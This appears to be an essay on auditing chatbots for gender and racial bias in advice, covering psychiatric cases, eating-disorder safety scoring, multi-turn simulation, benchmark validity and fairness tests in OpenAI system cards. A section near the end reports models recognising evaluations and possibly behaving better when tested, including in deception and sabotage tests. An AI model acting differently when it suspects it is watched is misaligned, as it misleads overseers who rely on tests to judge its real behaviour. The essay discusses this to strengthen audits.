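In GAMA-Bench, the gaps in punitive words and severity were largest for minor violence. A model might have a reason to treat some of those cases differently, since violence by men is more likely to cause serious injury. But the gap in full blame was largest, at 26 points, for invasions of privacy, where physical strength is irrelevant.

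A warmer answer isn't necessarily better. If a chatbot explains to Emily that she reads her boyfriend's messages because she feels insecure, and tells Greg to stop reading his girlfriend's messages, Emily gets more empathy but less clear advice. Her boyfriend, who never sees the conversation, may also be worse off.

### Psychiatric diagnosis and treatment

Other audits ask models to act as clinicians. Bouguettaya and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment*, gave four models ten psychiatric cases in three versions that left out the patient's race, implied it, or stated that the patient was African American. Two psychologists rated the answers for bias from 0 to 3. According to *Schizophrenia Diagnoses By Large Language Models Show Highest Likelihood Of Racial Bias*, a summary of the study, models were more likely to propose inferior treatment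 when a case stated or implied race. Diagnoses showed less bias, with most scores at 1.5 or below.

Treatment plans leave a model more choices than diagnoses do, so this pattern is plausible. But there were only ten cases, and none of the three versions described a White patient, so we can't rule out that stating any race would have changed the treatment. An auditor could check this by adding a version that says the patient is White.

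A larger audit by Pendse and colleagues used 97 psychiatric training cases. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes how they altered the names, pronouns and descriptions in these cases to signal 39 groups. The cases came with reference diagnoses, so the researchers could check the answers for errors as well as for differences between groups, and they found both.

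Studies of real patients cannot separate a model's bias from differences between patients. In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (2026), a DeepSeek model correctly screened 63% of White people and 48% of non-White people for anxiety. The two groups may have described their symptoms differently, so the gap could have arisen even if the model did not use race. The gap would still matter to patients, because the tool would be less accurate for one group.

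More referrals are not always better. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a test of nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds. *Mental Health Equity in LLMs* (Haider, Gorti and colleagues, 2025) notes that models were more likely to recommend mental-health assessments for marginalized groups, including Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients. An unnecessary assessment can delay treatment for the problem that brought someone to the hospital, but an audit that only counts referrals would record it as extra help.

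Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis*, tested whether GPT-4o associates symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder with one gender. They gave it sentences about symptoms and had it choose between "women", "men" and the irrelevant word "basketball". In a second version, they replaced the two genders with first names. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose "women" or a woman's name, excluding "basketball" and invalid answers.

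| Type of ADHD | Gender stated | Names | Women among Dutch patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive | 80.4% | 38.5% | 59.2% |
| Combined | 93.1% | 60.7% | 61.3% |

For inattentive symptoms, the result reversed when the options were names instead of "women" and "men". The order of the options may partly explain this, because "women" always came before "men" but the man's name always came before the woman's. Which result counts as biased also depends on the comparison data. The Dutch clinics had more female patients, while older studies found about twice as many men as women with ADHD. GPT-4o was matching symptoms to a gender rather than giving advice, so the study does not show that Emily and Greg would get different answers if both asked whether they had ADHD.

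### Averages and emergencies

Average scores can hide the failures that matter most. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer for Whom?*, gave three models 97 questions from an online eating-disorder forum, each with 16 short biographies that varied race, gender and body mass index (BMI). A model judge rated every answer in seven risk categories, such as encouraging disordered behavior or helping someone hide symptoms. Low risk earned two points, medium one and high none:

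safety score = points ÷ 14

An answer that was low-risk in six categories but told someone how to hide an eating disorder from their family would still score 12 out of 14, or 86%.

The researchers found differences by race, gender and especially BMI. These fit a stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin White women, which could leave other users with less protective answers. The BMI result is hard to interpret because the biographies gave both a current and a goal BMI. Someone who is already underweight and wants to lose more weight is in more immediate danger, so a more cautious answer may be appropriate. That reasoning doesn't justify the differences by race. Stating a vulnerability, such as a relapse, raised safety scores by 10 to 14 points, which suggests that models often missed signs of risk in the question.

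Detecting differences in rare failures takes many answers. Suppose a model misses a crisis in 1% of answers to Greg and 2% of answers to Emily. An auditor would need about 2,300 independent answers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. Average empathy could be the same for both groups despite this difference, so auditors should test crisis messages separately and report the number of failures rather than mixing them into an overall score. They also need more than one judge, since Liu and colleagues' judges could not agree on whether answers recommended a clinic.

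### Conversations that diverge

All of these audits scored single answers, but emotional support often runs over many messages. *MHSafeEval* (2026) uses simulated counseling to examine harms that emerge and grow over several turns, which tests with fixed prompts miss.

Whole conversations are harder to compare. If a chatbot first asks Greg about his sleep and Emily about her boss, their next messages have to differ, and the auditor is no longer comparing answers to the same text. Chance has the same effect. If two conversations have a 10% chance of parting at each reply, only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of pairs will still match after ten replies. An auditor can deal with this in three ways:

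- Script the user: fix all of the user's messages in advance, which keeps them identical but means that the user may ignore what the chatbot asks.
- Share a history: give the model the same earlier conversation with Emily's or Greg's name on it, and compare only the next answer. This is well controlled but cannot show how small differences build up.
- Simulate the user: have another model play Emily or Greg and respond naturally.

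Simulation adds a source of bias, because the model that plays the user has its own stereotypes. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes a safety test with simulated users, warns about this. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), four models filled in questionnaires on depression, anxiety and drinking as members of 120 groups. Their 28,800 responses did not resemble any real population. If a simulated Emily is more tearful than a simulated Greg, the chatbot may give them different advice because of the tearfulness rather than the name.

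One solution is to keep the simulator from knowing the user's group. A program would add the name to each message before the chatbot receives it, and remove names and gendered words from each reply before the simulator sees it. Both simulated users would follow the same instructions, so any systematic difference in how the conversations ended would come from the name, either directly or through earlier replies. The auditor would compare outcomes over many conversations, such as the share in which the chatbot recommended a specific service. Comparing pairs of conversations that both use the name Greg would show how much outcomes differ by chance.

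### What a stronger audit would add

For the message about the mother's death, an auditor could first ask clinicians what a good answer must contain, such as advice to use the free counseling sessions and a question about safety. Clinicians can probably agree on a few essentials even if they disagree about treatment. Scoring those essentials separately from warmth would show whether Emily and Greg got equally useful help.

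The audit should include neutral details, such as the "I'm a teacher" that Goel and colleagues used, as well as the usual range of cues and paraphrase controls. It should also use the chatbot's real system prompt. In their study, one set of instructions removed most of the unsupported explanations, so results for a model without those instructions may not apply to a product that has them.

A judge can sort references to identity into three kinds: asking whether identity matters, offering a relevant service, and claiming that identity caused the distress. Only the claim is unsupported when the user hasn't made that connection. People from the groups concerned should review a sample of all three, because immigrants, for example, could disagree about whether an unprompted remark about immigration is perceptive or presumptuous.

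## Whether a bias score predicts behaviour in real use

Suppose an audit finds that a chatbot tells women to ask for $1,200 less than men. That figure describes the answers to the auditor's prompts. Emily wants to know what the chatbot will tell her in an ordinary conversation, and whether it will cost her money. To get from the audit to Emily, researchers need evidence of construct validity, which comes in several kinds:

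- Content: the test covers the behavior it is supposed to measure. An audit that records only salary figures covers part of negotiation advice and misses company shares.
- Agreement: other tests of the same thing give similar results. The salary audits by Born and colleagues and by Kearney and colleagues fail this check, because their gender gaps point in opposite directions.
- Prediction: the score forecasts behavior outside the test, such as the advice people get in real chats.
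- Use: the evidence is strong enough for the decision someone wants to make with the score. A developer checking whether a new version got worse needs less evidence than an employer choosing a career coach for its staff.

### Short tests and longer writing

Many bias benchmarks score only a single word or a choice from a list. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a benchmark predicts bias in longer text.

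The short test gave a model an occupation followed by "is", such as "accountant is", and calculated the probability that the next word would come from a list of male words ("he", "boy") or female words ("she", "girl"). The study used 40 occupations, half held mostly by women and half mostly by men. For the longer tests, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do the job, profiles of imaginary product users, and reading exercises for people learning English. A text counted as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male. Each model wrote 30 or 64 texts per occupation and task.

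The researchers calculated three scores, each averaged over the occupations:

neutrality = average of |m − f|

skew = average of (m − f)

stereotype = average of (s − a)

Here m and f are the probabilities of a male and a female result, s is the probability of the gender more common in the job, and a is the probability of the other gender. The same model can look very biased on one score and not biased at all on another. Suppose a model makes 90% of nurses female and 90% of engineers male. Its neutrality and stereotype scores are both 0.8, but its skew is 0 because the skews of the two jobs cancel out. If it instead makes everyone male, neutrality and skew are both 1 and the stereotype score is 0.

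The table shows the correlation between models' rankings on the short test and on each longer task. A negative figure means the order tended to reverse.

| Longer task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The correlations average 0.12, and none is statistically significant. But Lum and colleagues could get next-word probabilities for only seven of the nine models that did the longer tasks (three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM, not GPT-4 or Mixtral). With seven models, a rank correlation has to be about 0.79 to pass the usual 5% threshold, so a moderately useful test could easily have failed to reach it.

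They also asked whether someone using the short test to choose among the seven models would pick the least biased one. The choice was wrong in all nine comparisons. This is weaker evidence against the test than it seems, because if the comparisons were independent, a random choice would be wrong every time with probability (6/7)⁹, or about 25%. Their definition of "least biased" is also a problem for skew and stereotype. They took the lowest score, even if it was negative, so a model that made nearly every character female would rank as least biased on skew.

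I think anyone who cites a short test as evidence about longer writing has to show that the test predicts longer writing, and this study provides no evidence that it does.

Scores on the longer tasks were also only weakly correlated with each other. Averaged over the three scores, the correlation was 0.04 between stories and profiles, 0.06 between stories and exercises, and 0.18 between profiles and exercises. Using longer tasks is not enough to make a test's results apply to other tasks, so an audit of salary advice may be a poor guide to how a model advises the same people about grief.

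Careless wording of the short test probably doesn't fully explain its poor results. The researchers tried ten wordings of each task on the Llama 2 models, and scores varied more between versions of the short test than between versions of a longer one. But averaging over the ten wordings did not produce a strong correlation across occupations.

These tasks measure the gender of invented characters rather than the content of advice, and nothing in the prompts indicates who the user is. A model could make every accountant in its stories a man and still give Emily and Greg the same salary figure. The models tested are also several generations old.

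### The same question with and without answer options

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave models the same questions in different formats. One of the benchmarks was BBQ, which describes a situation and asks, for example, which of two students needs tutoring. Across five models, scores were on average 4.8 percentage points better when the model answered freely than when it chose from a list. One model's score rose from 90% to 99%.

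A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the free-text ones, so models may look less biased in free text only because the judge was lenient. Gringras therefore attributes the gap to the whole procedure, not to the models. There is also no fixed conversion between formats. Free-text answers scored 19.6 points better on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) but 9.2 points worse on a general knowledge test.

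Products also often run a model inside a scaffold, which is software that divides up a task or has several copies of the model work on it. In a larger experiment with six models and four safety benchmarks, a scaffold that split questions into parts, usually removing the answer options, lowered the combined safety score by 7.3 points. Two other scaffolds changed the score by less than a point. The effect varied widely between models. On the same sycophancy questions, the splitting scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. If a company builds a negotiation coach out of several model calls, an audit of the model alone may not show how the coach behaves.

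### Matching the test to the behavior

According to the correspondence principle in psychology, a measure predicts behavior best when the two are equally specific. *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* (Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan, 2025) applies this principle to language models. It cites a study of how people responded to a case of workplace discrimination over hair. Participants' automatic attitudes toward Afrocentric hair predicted their responses better than their general attitudes toward Black people did.

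Morehouse and colleagues sort tests of language models into three levels. For the job offer, they might look like this:

| Level | Test | What it could most directly show |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Complete "The marketing manager said that" with "he" or "she" | Whether the model links the job with a gender |
| Decision | Give one salary figure for Emily and one for Greg | Whether the model sets different figures when forced to name one |
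| Naturalistic output | Answer the full request for negotiation advice | What advice a user like Emily would get |

No level is best for every purpose. A researcher studying what a model learned from its training text has good reason to test associations, but it is a mistake to use a result from one level to answer a question about another. In research on gender and occupations, Morehouse and colleagues found reports of strong bias in word associations and reports of almost none in résumé ratings. They suggest that developers may have trained models specifically to behave well on tasks such as hiring, in which case both results could be right.

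They also predict that tests on the same level will agree with each other more than tests on different levels. This has not been settled. Lum and colleagues' longer tasks agreed with each other no better than with the short test, which gives the prediction little support, but their study compared rankings of several models, whereas the prediction is about different prompts given to one model.

People use chatbots for thousands of purposes, and nobody can write a specific test for each. An auditor has to choose a few uses that are common or risky and avoid generalizing from them to others.

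### A fairness score in OpenAI's reports

Developers describe a new model's abilities and risks in reports called system cards. Lum and colleagues note that Google and Anthropic tested earlier models with BBQ and described lower bias scores as improvements. OpenAI has used a test that is closer to real conversation and grew out of its 2024 study of user names.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the user gives a name, such as Ashley or Brian, the model greets them, and the user makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." GPT-4o then rates whether the answers to women's and men's names differ in ways that reflect harmful stereotypes. OpenAI chose more than 600 requests that had produced high rates of bias in an older model, GPT-4o mini. OpenAI describes them as about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic and divides the result by ten to estimate bias in typical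 use.

The card presents the results as a chart, with no figures or interpretation in the text. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published three months earlier, reports in its text that GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-5.1 and that its score was within the confidence intervals of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

Dividing by ten doesn't affect comparisons between models, because every score shrinks by the same factor, but it can badly mislead a reader who takes the result as a real-world rate. Suppose the old model shows bias on 10% of the difficult requests and 1% of ordinary ones, so dividing by ten gives its correct rate on ordinary requests. A new model also shows bias on 1% of ordinary requests, but its failures are unrelated to the old model's. It will then show bias on only about 1% of the difficult requests, and its reported rate will be 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. Models from one company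 probably share many failures, so the real error should be smaller. Still, choosing questions that one model failed will tend to make its successors look less biased than they are.

If GPT-4o remains the judge, a change in the score can't come from a change of judge. But OpenAI's evidence that GPT-4o agrees with people comes from answers by models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may differ in subtler ways. An auditor could check whether GPT-4o still agrees with people by having them rate a sample of GPT-5.6's answers.

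The bigger weakness is coverage. The test compares only men's and women's names, although OpenAI's 2024 study also covered race. It leaves out age, disability and dialect, and it counts harmful stereotypes but not differences in quality. The overall score also combines advice with fairytales, and the 2024 study found the most stereotyping in stories. The score is therefore poor evidence about career or mental-health advice, though it is reasonable for checking that a new version hasn't become worse on known problems.

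OpenAI may have stopped publishing the results of even that check. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no bias section between the alignment and preparedness chapters, where the two earlier cards had one, and its reference list no longer includes the fairness study. OpenAI may still run the test internally.

The GPT-5.6 card describes a better method for predicting real behaviour, though OpenAI applies it to problems other than bias. To forecast how often GPT-5.6 would produce disallowed content, the company took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last answer, and labelled the results. It checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the forecasts with GPT-5.5's actual behaviour. The median error was a factor of 1.2, so a forecast of 0.10% would typically mean a real rate between about 0.08% and 0.12%.

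A fairness version would replay real requests for advice under different names. Checking it would be harder, because each real user gets only one answer, so nobody sees what the chatbot would have told them under another name. But auditors could check parts of it, for example by comparing the salary figures in simulated answers to women with those in real answers to women.

### Whether models recognize a bias test

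A bias score could also mislead if the model recognizes the test and answers more carefully than usual. In OpenAI's simulation of its staff's coding work, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. The rate in the original traffic was 0.76%. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such awareness in 41% to 51% of Astra's answers in tests for deception and sabotage, and concluded that the low rate of misbehavior in those tests was not substantial evidence either way.

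We can't assume these rates apply to bias tests, because a request for salary advice signed "Emily" looks much more ordinary than an invitation to sabotage a project. The models in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit usually recognized bias tests when asked what the comparisons were for, but that doesn't show that a model would notice a test unprompted, or that noticing would change its advice.

The design of the test probably has a large effect on whether the model can tell it is being tested. A model can easily guess the purpose of a side-by-side comparison of two candidates who differ only in race. This is harder when counterfactual pairs are split across separate sessions, because the model never sees the other version. Using real conversations should also help, because in the GPT-5.6 card the model very rarely reasoned about grading or monitoring when it continued ordinary chats.

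An auditor who can read a model's reasoning could borrow another of OpenAI's checks, which is to recalculate a result without the tasks in which a model showed awareness of being evaluated. Astra had 53% fewer serious misbehavior flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 57% fewer after the researchers removed every task in which either model showed this awareness, so visible awareness did not account for the improvement. An auditor of salary advice could likewise recalculate the gap between Emily and Greg without the pairs in which the model mentioned a test. This would give only limited reassurance, because a model may recognize a test without saying so.

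### From different advice to different outcomes

Even a perfect measure of bias in a model's advice would not measure the harm that advice causes. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels at which unfairness can arise. At the model level, outputs differ between groups. At the system level, people and organizations act on those outputs. At the society level, many such actions together change who has money, health and opportunities. In one of the paper's examples, speech recognition makes more mistakes with African American Vernacular English, and the errors become much more serious if a court puts the faulty transcript in its records.

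In the job offer example, advice also affects what users request, which in turn affects their pay. Suppose the chatbot tells Greg and men like him to ask for $98,000, and Emily and women like her to ask for $88,000. If 60% of users follow the advice and the rest ask for $92,000 regardless, the average gap in requests is 60% of $10,000, or $6,000. If the employer grants half of the amount requested above its $85,000 offer, the average gap in pay is $3,000.

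Identical advice can also lead to a gap between men and women. Suppose a model tells everyone to ask for $98,000, but only 70% of men and 50% of women do so, while the rest accept $85,000. The average salary that men ask for or accept would be $2,600 higher than women's. An employer who reacts badly to women who negotiate would widen the gap further. An audit of the advice would correctly find no bias in the text.

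Evidence on whether people follow advice therefore matters as much as evidence on the advice itself. Luettgau and colleagues' trial relied on self-reports, and a person's report that they followed some advice doesn't establish that they asked an employer for a particular sum.

A randomized trial could measure how the gender suggested by a user's name changes a chatbot's advice, and how that change affects pay. Researchers would recruit people with real job offers and use a program to replace each person's name with a randomly chosen man's or woman's name before the messages reached the chatbot. Some women would receive the advice the chatbot writes for men, and others the advice it writes for women. Comparing the pay of these two groups would isolate the effect of the advice from other differences between women and men. The same comparison among men would show whether the effect differs between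 women and men.

If pay after negotiation has a standard deviation of $10,000, researchers would need about 175 people in each group, or 700 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a $3,000 effect on final pay. A study of that size is practical, but it would give some participants advice that the researchers suspect is worse. A less risky design would show people the advice, ask what salary they plan to request, and then show them the other version before they negotiate. This would measure the advice's effect on the salary people plan to request, but not on their final pay.

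For the message about the mother's death, the outcome could be whether the person books one of the free counseling sessions. Measuring this might change how much weight auditors give to warmth. If a warmer answer makes people more likely to book, a seemingly trivial difference in tone has practical consequences. If tone doesn't affect bookings, auditors should worry more about whether the answer mentions the sessions at all.
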